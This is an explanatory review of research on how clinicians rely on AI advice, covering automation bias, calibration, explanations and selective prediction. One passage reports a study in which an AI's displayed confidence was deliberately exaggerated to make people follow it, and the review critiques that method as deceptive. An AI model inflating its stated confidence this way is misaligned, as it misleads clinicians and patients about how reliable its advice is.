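AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers, working alone, marked a suspicious area. With the AI, only two did, although the AI itself had marked three areas. It gave those areas scores of only 35, 35 and 10, which may have reassured the readers. Advice that is technically a false alarm can therefore still help a reader who would have been more alarmed without it.

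When the AI missed a cancer, readers also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second (0.44, compared with 0.47 without the AI). This difference is small and does not prove that readers missed cancers because they searched less thoroughly. They may have seen a cancer but judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

Readers became less likely to recall women for more tests both when the AI missed a cancer and when it marked a healthy breast. All the readers first read the mammograms without AI, so a general shift towards recalling fewer women could explain part of both results. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also notes that the study included few cases in which the AI correctly marked nothing, and that the readers had little experience working with AI.

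### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

Clinicians might correct misplaced trust in AI by seeing how their patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

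| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug's effectiveness (0–100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
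| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a meaningless label. In the second, they gave patients a useless drug and believed it worked. Physicians who more often gave the drug to "low sensitivity" patients also rated it more effective for those patients. Vinas and colleagues asked physicians how reliable they considered the AI in the first experiment only, and the physicians' answers did not predict how they treated patients.

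Following the labels also limited what physicians could learn. In the second experiment, they left only about seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they rarely saw such patients recover without the drug. Their ratings of the drug for this group were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. They may have based their ratings on those recoveries without considering how many patients would have recovered anyway.

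Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. The evidence against the labels was also weaker than it looks. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 "high" and 17 "low" patients. With numbers that small, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more between the two groups' recovery rates about one time in six, so a physician could not rule out a modest real difference from the outcomes.

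That excuse is weaker for the belief that the useless drug was effective. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, and both groups recovered equally often. The average rating of the drug's effectiveness for these patients was still 47 out of 100. The experiments had no comparison group without labels, so they cannot show how much of the overrating the AI caused. An earlier study by the same team found similar behaviour in members of the public.

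### Whether people take more advice on harder tasks

Clinicians have more reason to take advice on hard cases, and there is some evidence that people are more likely to take it then. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites research in which people were willing to wait longer for AI advice on harder tasks. The radiology residents studied by Cîrlig and colleagues changed their classifications much more often when they had been unsure. But the first result doesn't show that people followed the advice, and neither result shows that they followed it when they should have.

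Hard cases also make advice difficult to check. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people accept advice without checking it when the risk of an error doesn't seem to justify the effort. A radiologist can check advice about an obvious fracture in seconds, but checking advice about a faint patch might require a search through old scans. If the theory is right, a busy radiologist could want advice more for the patch than for the fracture, yet be less likely to verify it.

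How much this matters depends on the AI's accuracy on hard cases. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* cites a study of computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The technology helped radiologists detect easy cancers but made them worse at detecting difficult ones. Results on hard cases were better in a newer study, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, where emergency medicine specialists' performance on subtle cases of collapsed lung rose by 42.6 percentage points with AI help. The paper also concludes from earlier research that junior doctors gain the most from correct alerts and are the most easily misled by incorrect ones.

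### Why studies disagree about the greater danger

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, found that rejecting correct advice lowered performance more than following incorrect advice did, the opposite of the conclusion from the mammogram experiments. Their 125 participants, who included radiologists, other physicians and trainees, looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. They assessed each case in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with its answer plus markings on the scan. The markings made participants less likely to reject correct advice, and helped most on difficult cases with a bleed.

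Underreliance was also associated with high uncertainty. This can be true even if unsure people take more advice, because unsure clinicians are wrong more often and so receive more corrections. They could accept a larger share of those corrections and still reject more in total.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found more underreliance than overreliance outside medicine too, in teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems. When one system confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. A clinician who consults several AI tools might have the same problem if one of them supports a mistaken diagnosis.

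Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the AI's error rate. The table shows a clinician who is right 70% of the time alone and switches to the AI's answer in a third of the cases where they disagree, whether or not the AI is right. Each case has two possible answers, and the clinician's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Overreliance (share of all decisions) | Underreliance (share of all decisions) | Clinician's accuracy with AI |
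|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 18% | 77% |
| 70% | 7% | 14% | 70% |
| 50% | 12% | 10% | 63% |

The clinician behaves identically in every row, but researchers testing the most accurate AI would conclude that the problem was underreliance, while those testing the least accurate would conclude that it was overreliance. In the experiments, the AI was right on 85% of the decisions in Barrett's study and about 80% in most of Cabitza's settings, but on only 53% of the mammograms that Taib and colleagues used. Within a single experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, while a standard AI with explanations raised it by over four, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

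Simulated advice can also change the result, because real AI systems tend to be wrong on cases that people find hard. In the Barrett's study, the endoscopists' unaided answers were right 73% of the time when the AI was right, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong, so there were fewer right answers for wrong advice to change. Researchers who invent an AI's errors can put them on clear cases, where clinicians have more right answers to lose but should also spot the errors more easily. Such an experiment shows that people can follow wrong advice, but gives a poor estimate of how often a real system would mislead them on ambiguous cases.

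The size of the harm also depends on what researchers compare the wrong advice with. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed written cases and could consult GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Half received advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted, and the rest received error-free advice. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and about 70% consulted the model.

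Physicians who received flawed AI advice scored 73.3%, and those who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The quality of the advice had a large effect even on trained physicians, but because no group worked without AI, the study can't show how much flawed advice lowered scores compared with no advice. If error-free advice raised scores by 10 points, for example, then flawed advice lowered them by only about 4.

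Finally, tests of wrong advice include far more AI errors than clinicians would meet in practice. The AI missed a cancer in 23% of the mammograms chosen by Taib and colleagues. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a systematic review covering 447,676 screening mammograms, found that AI systems missed a cancer in 0.02% to 0.12% of them, depending on the threshold for marking a mammogram as suspicious. False alarms were much more common, at 11% to 72%.

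If an AI missed between 2 and 12 cancers among 10,000 women, and readers detected 71% of those cancers alone but only 39% with the AI, then readers using the AI would miss between one and four more of them. This estimate is rough because it combines different systems and thresholds. Readers might also trust an AI more if it rarely missed anything, and so overlook a larger share of the cancers that it did miss.

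The Swedish MASAI trial measured the overall effect of AI support in real screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 64 cancers per 10,000 women, compared with 50 for standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 15.5 per 10,000 women compared with 17.6. These results include any cancers that readers overlooked because the AI had missed them.

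A system that helps on average in one trial may not stay accurate in every hospital. Hall quotes an editorial on the Taib study by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that readers used to an accurate AI may not notice if it gets worse after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of mammograms that represents its own patients.

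## How the AI states its confidence and its reasons

Regular tests can show a hospital how often its AI is wrong, but a clinician needs to know whether it is wrong about the patient in front of them. Many systems therefore display a confidence level with each prediction, and some also give reasons, such as a highlighted area on a scan or a written explanation.

The confidence an AI displays should let clinicians distinguish cases where it is probably right from cases where it may be wrong, a property researchers call discrimination. Calibration does not guarantee discrimination, since a program that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated but does not distinguish between patients.

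### Why calibration on average can mislead

An AI's confidence can mislead a clinician about the patients the clinician is unsure of, even when that confidence varies between patients and is well calibrated overall. In the invented example below, a radiologist and an AI each estimate the chance of pneumonia in the same 400 patients.

| Radiologist's own estimate | Patients with pneumonia when the AI's output is 40% | Patients with pneumonia when the AI's output is 70% |
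|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 of 100 | (no patients) |
| 50% | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| 95% | (no patients) | 95 of 100 |
| All patients | 80 of 200 (40%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

Both the radiologist and the AI are perfectly calibrated. But among the 200 patients about whom the radiologist is unsure, pneumonia is less common when the AI's output is higher. A radiologist who treats these patients when the output is 70%, and not when it is 40%, makes the right decision for only 90 of the 200, fewer than the 100 expected from tossing a coin.

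This could happen if the radiologist gives too little weight to patients' histories, which the AI does not have. Suppose an X-ray looks like pneumonia, so the AI gives a 70% probability of pneumonia, but the radiologist is unsure because the patient has no fever or cough. If those facts deserve more weight than the radiologist gave them, the patient probably does not have pneumonia.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that in some situations no rational clinician can make the best possible decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated AI. They assume that a rational clinician who would treat a patient at one level of confidence would also treat if either the AI's confidence or their own were higher.

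Their solution is for the AI's confidence to remain informative at each level of the clinician's own confidence. They call it perfectly aligned if disease never becomes less common as either number rises. If h and a are the clinician's and the AI's estimates for one group of patients, and h′ and a′ are estimates at least as high for another group, then

P(disease | h, a) ≤ P(disease | h′, a′)

The example breaks this rule because, in the unsure group, 55% have pneumonia at the lower AI output but only 45% at the higher one. The loss from following the sensible rule is at most proportional to the size of the violation. An AI that is both aligned in this sense and calibrated overall has human-aligned calibration.

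Developers can achieve this through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the clinician's confidence. For the 200 patients the radiologist in the example is unsure about, the AI would show 55% instead of 40%, and 45% instead of 70%. A radiologist who treated only patients above 50% would then make the right decision for 110 of these 200 patients instead of 90.

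Multicalibration requires the clinician to enter an estimate before seeing the AI's, and the developer to have data on enough past patients at every combination of the two estimates. The developer must also know which of those patients had the disease, which is hardest to establish for ambiguous cases. Because clinicians differ in calibration, a correction based on one group of radiologists may not suit another.

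### Tests of human-aligned confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the effect in existing data on 471 Americans who did four tasks, such as recognising a city from a photograph. In the city task, the AI's confidence was almost perfectly aligned with the participants' own, and people with AI help did better than the AI alone. In the other three tasks, alignment was worse and the AI alone did better than people with its help. There were only four tasks, so other differences between them could explain this.

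In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) describe an experiment they ran with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for everyone, but the researchers chose which cards to show so that its confidence was better aligned with some participants' confidence than with others'.

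When participants' first guess was not the best one, those with a better-aligned AI switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the choice of cards also changed how often the AI disagreed with participants, and an AI can correct an error only if it disagrees. The test of multicalibration was fairer because the researchers changed the AI's numbers but not the cards. Multicalibration raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points, although it left much of the misalignment in place. No comparable experiment with clinicians has yet shown how much they would gain from better alignment.

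### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

If people give AI advice too little weight, a developer could compensate by making the AI look surer than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, with members of the public doing the same four kinds of task. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was roughly calibrated and right on 78% to 90% of questions, while people working alone were right on 64% to 73%.

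Vodrahalli and colleagues first modelled how people respond to advice, and found that about half the time they did not change their answer or confidence at all. They then looked for the display that would make people's final answers most accurate. In log-odds, their formula for the AI's preferred answer is

displayed log-odds = α × (AI's log-odds) + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's actual confidence. Raising β to 1 would turn a confidence of 55% into 77%, and 90% into 96%. The best-fitting display had a large β, so even the least confident advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

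In the main experiment, 50 Americans per task randomly received either honest or exaggerated advice, and exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly every task. In a repeat with 100 British participants and two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the exaggerated advice. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate, which would fit with exaggeration mainly making people follow advice more often.

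Clinicians also underuse AI, as the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did, but exaggerating the AI's confidence could easily harm them on ambiguous cases. Exaggeration raises confidence most when it is near 50%, where the AI has the least evidence. For the faint patch on the radiologist's X-ray, the displayed confidence would rise from 55% to 77%, and the radiologist could no longer tell from it that the AI was nearly guessing. If the AI is no more accurate than the clinician on such cases, pushing the clinician towards its answer has no benefit.

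Exaggeration also deceives the clinician. If the software reported a 55% chance of disease as 77%, a doctor who treats only above 70% would treat a patient they would otherwise have left untreated, without knowing that the number had been changed. If the doctor repeats the figure to the patient, the patient is deceived too. Clinicians who found out might start to discount every number, including the accurate ones. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say that it is not suitable for practical use. They did not test clinicians or study how people adapt over time.

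Multicalibration also changes the displayed number, but the new number matches the actual rate of disease among patients about whom the clinician is equally sure. In the pneumonia example, 45% of the patients with a displayed 45% have the disease. A hospital could tell its clinicians exactly how it adjusts the numbers without giving them a reason to trust the numbers less.

### How well current models state their confidence

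All these methods need some signal that the AI is less likely to be right, and language models often state high confidence when they are wrong. RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam") tests for this on 200 difficult radiology cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each answer came with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A right answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

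The maximum score was 2,000, or 10 points per case. A model that got half the cases right and stated full confidence in every answer would score zero. If it instead answered "I don't know" on 60 of the 100 cases it got wrong, it would score 600 without making any more correct diagnoses.

On the benchmark, which penalises confident errors, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but its confident errors kept it from being the top-scoring model. Open models and those trained for medicine answered nearly every case, often wrongly and with medium or high confidence. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) similarly warns that a model can become more accurate on average and still make an unacceptable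 number of high-risk errors.

Accuracy on such cases has risen quickly. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) found that the best model was right 30% of the time on the first version of the benchmark, compared with 83% for radiologists. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, above radiology trainees' 45%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Developers have released newer models since RadLE 2.0, so its scores probably understate what the best models can now do.

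The score is also a limited measure of calibration. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at every confidence level, a model gets the best expected score by giving full confidence to any answer that is more likely right than wrong. A high score would then show that the model holds back when it would probably be wrong, but not that its answers with a confidence of 4 are right more often than those with a confidence of 2.

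### Training models to state their confidence

Several research teams are training models to give more accurate confidence ratings. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) did this with two small models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. They generated ten answers to each question and trained each model to state a confidence close to the share that were right. They also trained the models on versions of the questions with the image blacked out, so that their confidence would fall when they could not use the image.

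The table shows results for MedGemma, one of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that the model states higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SteerConf is a competing method that asks the model the same question with different instructions about how cautious to be, then combines the results.

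| Questions | Method | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (OmniMedVQA) | Untrained model | 0.146 | 0.63 |
| | SteerConf | 0.050 | 0.69 |
| | New training | 0.184 | 0.93 |
| Hardest (MedXpertQA) | Untrained model | 0.656 | 0.49 |
| | SteerConf | 0.487 | 0.50 |
| | New training | 0.184 | 0.51 |

On the easier questions, SteerConf had the lowest calibration error, mainly because it gave most answers a confidence close to the model's average accuracy. The new training had a higher calibration error but was far better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This result somewhat overstates how well the new training works, because its training questions came from the same dataset as the test questions.

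On the hardest questions, the new training reduced calibration error by more than 70%, but the model's confidence was almost no guide to which answers were right. The model was right only about 23% of the time, and the training mostly lowered its confidence in general. A clinician would know not to trust the model much on such questions, but not when to make an exception. A report of "60% lower calibration error" could therefore hide that the model's confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in the cases where clinicians most want help.

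Larger models are only slightly better calibrated. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested one family of models on questions about radiology images. The calibration error of their stated confidence was 0.26 for a model with 2 billion parameters and 0.21 for one with 32 billion.

Training can also help with longer output. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained to rate its confidence in the radiology reports it wrote. After training, factual precision, a measure of how much of the output is correct, was 47% at a confidence of 6 or more and 64% at a confidence of 10. Before training, it stayed between 43% and 45% as confidence rose. The trained model's ratings could help a radiologist decide what to check first. But the model gave its highest rating only 53 times, compared with 1,379 before training, and much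 of the output with that rating was still wrong.

### What clinicians do with a displayed confidence

A good confidence rating helps only if clinicians respond to it sensibly. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone and then with an AI that was right 81% of the time. In later stages, the AI also showed a probability for each diagnosis and marked the suspected tumour.

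Rezaeian and colleagues report that when the AI displayed low confidence, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer to decide, with no matching gain in accuracy. High displayed confidence increased trust but lowered accuracy, which they attribute to overreliance. The study was small, and clinicians went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Images on which an AI has low confidence also tend to be harder, which could explain some of the extra time.

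A low confidence score may fail to improve accuracy because it gives clinicians grounds to doubt the AI without showing them the right answer. A radiologist who sees 55% confidence for the faint patch has good reason to ignore the AI, but still has to decide whether the patch is a nodule. Spending extra time on the case helps only if the radiologist can use it to find new evidence, such as an old X-ray.

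A system could ask clinicians to judge whether the AI is right, instead of displaying its confidence as a number. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 written cases, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system that takes patients' histories. The correct diagnosis was on the list in half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

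The physicians who answered this extra question made the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They recognised when the list contained the right diagnosis 87% of the time, but noticed when it did not only 36% of the time. To answer the question, they had to judge the AI's reliability without any new information.

Physicians who correctly judged whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis were more likely to make that diagnosis (54.5%) than those who misjudged the list (20.8%). A physician who recognises a disease can also see whether it is on the list, so better judgement of the AI may not have caused the better diagnoses. With only ten physicians in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

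AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a third study, in which Jiyoung Song and colleagues looked at confidence and reasons together. Ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model. In one version, GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, the older GPT-4o received the images and was right 27% of the time.

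The odds that readers handled the advice well were almost four times as high when the model was confident (odds ratio 3.82). Greater expertise roughly doubled the odds. The result for confidence does not prove that readers used it to tell right advice from wrong, because readers who simply follow a confident model will also do well if it is usually right.

### Explanations that persuade

Reasons could help more than a confidence number, because a clinician can check them against the patient. But a good explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the study by Song and colleagues, higher-quality explanations made readers' odds of rejecting a right suggestion 21% lower and their odds of accepting a wrong one 71% higher. For one patient with a mass in the chest wall, GPT gave a wrong diagnosis with a detailed description of the scan, and four of five readers accepted it. More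 expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared explanations for lay people and physicians in two large experiments. Participants saw an image classifier's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images.

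The 623 lay participants judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. The table shows how much the classifier's advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Prediction and confidence only | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |
| Overall | +4.8 | +7.7 |

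The written explanation made people follow the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. This helped overall only because the AI was right on 83% of the images. On ambiguous moles, it might be right only half the time. If so, and if the effects stayed the same, its advice would lower accuracy by about 3 points without the explanation and 4 points with it.

Ambiguous images also make it easy to write a plausible explanation for the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V often cited signs of disease that were only partly present or hard to see, but rarely invented them. For example, the classifier mistook one harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation correctly described the mole's two halves as mismatched. Irregular shape is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be irregular too.

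The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for a wider range of skin conditions. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with the prediction and confidence alone and gained least from the written explanations. Unlike lay people, they were not misled by wrong advice.

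Zewe quotes Xu's view that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form an opinion. That may partly explain why wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy less than lay people's, but the physicians' accuracy was also low to begin with. If they are right 11.5% of the time on their own, wrong advice can lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, which is less than lay people lost. Xu and colleagues also caution that the two experiments are not directly comparable. The results do not show that physicians would resist wrong advice in a field they know well, where their accuracy would start higher and could fall further.

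### Explanations that help with checking

A 2026 experiment had the opposite result for written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists worked either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, another older model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

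| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors. However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. One patient had cancer that had spread throughout the body from a blind eye. The step-by-step output correctly named melanoma of the eye, but the list of five diagnoses did not include it. Radiologists who saw the reasoning therefore got better advice on this case, as well as a different format.

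The step-by-step version was right on one more case than the brief version. That could account for at most 5 of the 7.2 percentage points separating the two groups of radiologists, and only if every radiologist followed the better advice on that case and would otherwise have been wrong. Some of the gain may come from the explanation itself, but the difference between the step-by-step and brief versions was no longer statistically significant after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. To isolate the effect of explanations, a study would have to keep the diagnosis the same and change only the reasons, as Xu and colleagues did.

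The two experiments also tested different kinds of explanation. In the skin study, GPT-4V had to justify a prediction another model had already made, so it produced arguments for wrong predictions as well as right ones. In the radiology study, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning and its diagnosis together, and a radiologist could look for the step where it went wrong. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and were working in their own specialty. The primary care physicians in the skin study knew much less about the conditions they were diagnosing, so they were probably less able to check the explanations.

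## When the AI should advise, abstain or decide alone

Even with good confidence ratings and explanations, the clinician has to decide whether to follow the AI's advice. A hospital could instead choose in advance which cases should come with advice. It could also let the AI decide some cases without a clinician.

### Two rules that conflict

One sensible rule is for the AI to advise when it is confident, because its prediction is then more likely to be right. Another is for it to advise when the clinician is unsure, because advice can then most easily improve the decision. The two rules conflict when the AI and the clinician are both confident or both unsure.

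| | AI confident | AI unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician unsure** | Both rules favour advice | The rules conflict: the clinician needs help, but the AI has little to offer |
| **Clinician sure** | The rules conflict: the AI may be able to correct an error, but the clinician sees no need for help | Both rules favour silence |

Under either rule, the junior doctor who hesitates over a rib should see the AI's 95%, and the radiologist who recognises an old scar should not see its 50%. The rules conflict when the radiologist cannot tell whether the faint patch is a nodule and the AI gives it 55%. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this combination.

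When the clinician and the AI are both sure but disagree, an alert could prompt a second look, though only if the clinician has already entered an answer.

Whether the AI counts as unsure also depends on the treatment threshold. If antibiotics are warranted once the probability of pneumonia reaches 10%, the AI is unsure about treatment when its output is close to 10%. An output of 50% clearly favours antibiotics, so a system that hid every output between 30% and 70% would withhold useful advice.

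### How selective prediction works

Selective prediction follows the rule based on the AI's confidence. It usually works like this:

1. The AI estimates the probability of disease, and the system converts this into confidence in an answer. An output of 5%, for example, means 95% confidence in "no disease".
2. The system compares that confidence with a minimum level that its developers have set.
3. If the confidence is high enough, the clinician sees the prediction. If not, the system withholds it and tells the clinician so.
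4. The clinician makes the decision in either case.

Setting a minimum confidence level involves a trade-off. Suppose a calibrated AI judges 1,000 patients, with 95% confidence for 500 of them, 80% for 300 and 60% for 200.

| Minimum confidence | Predictions shown | Accuracy of predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld | Right predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 83.5% | 0 | 0 |
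| 70% | 800 | 89.4% | 80 | 120 |
| 90% | 500 | 95.0% | 140 | 360 |

Raising the confidence level below which an AI withholds its predictions makes the ones it shows more accurate, but most of the ones it withholds are right. Whether withholding them is worthwhile depends on how well clinicians do without them, so the best level cannot be set from the AI's confidence alone. If clinicians working alone are right for 70% of the 200 most difficult patients, they probably don't need an AI that is right for 60%. If they are right for only 50%, the same predictions could help them.

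Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention with a simulation. They collect the answers clinicians give without AI, and assume that clinicians would give the same answers when told that the AI has abstained.

### An experiment with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. About a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and nearly all the rest were physicians. The clinicians judged patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem with three common causes. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with drugs that remove excess fluid, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each case required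 three treatment decisions.

The 45 cases came from real patients. At least four physicians reviewed each patient's records, and the researchers averaged the physicians' opinions to set the reference standard. An AI trained on chest X-rays and health records scored each possible cause from 0 to 100, which produced 135 predictions. The researchers identified 28 of these as potentially harmful, and about 90% of those 28 were wrong.

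Each clinician first judged three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six patients had at least one of the 28 harmful predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful predictions but still saw the rest. Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not mean the AI had ruled the condition in or out.

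The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

| | Clinician alone | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treating a condition the patient did not have) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (not treating a condition the patient had) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

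Withholding the AI's predictions prevented nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Of every 100 patients with a condition, clinicians left 31 untreated when working alone and 42 when the AI abstained. That increase was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

The increase in false negatives is relative to having no AI. Compared with showing the harmful predictions, withholding them left false negatives about the same and reduced false positives. A hospital that already displays every prediction might gain from hiding the doubtful ones, though Jabbour and colleagues did not report a direct test of the difference between 50% and 55%. They also warn that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in these patients. If so, the accuracy figures make abstention look better than it is.

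The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison between cases with and without AI. False negatives rose in both groups. A general tendency to treat less in later cases could explain this, but it should also have reduced false positives, which did not fall in either group.

A real system would abstain less accurately than this one. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, but a hospital's software would have to rely on something like the AI's confidence, so it would show some confident errors and hide more of the correct predictions. However, the table leaves out the benefit of the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right and visible to all the clinicians. The experiment therefore does not show that selective prediction is worse than no AI across all decisions.

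### How clinicians interpret the AI's silence

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took abstention to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that abstention did not mean this. The visible predictions may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the AI gives heart failure a score of 85 but abstains on pneumonia. The clinician has a good explanation for the breathing problem and may treat the heart failure without giving antibiotics.

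In a wildlife conservation task that Jabbour and colleagues cite, abstention reduced the harm from wrong advice. But the AI in that study showed either all its predictions or none, so people never had to interpret a missing prediction alongside visible ones. A hospital might avoid this problem by withholding all three predictions together, but that would also hide the good ones.

Clinicians who interpret a real system's silence as "no disease" could conclude the opposite of what its output implies. Only 8% of the patients in the data that Jabbour and colleagues used to set the AI's thresholds had COPD. If a calibrated AI abstained whenever its estimate was between 30% and 70%, its silence about COPD would mean that the patient's risk was at least 30%, nearly four times the average. A message such as "uncertain, but above average risk" would give the clinician more information than "the model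 defers to you".

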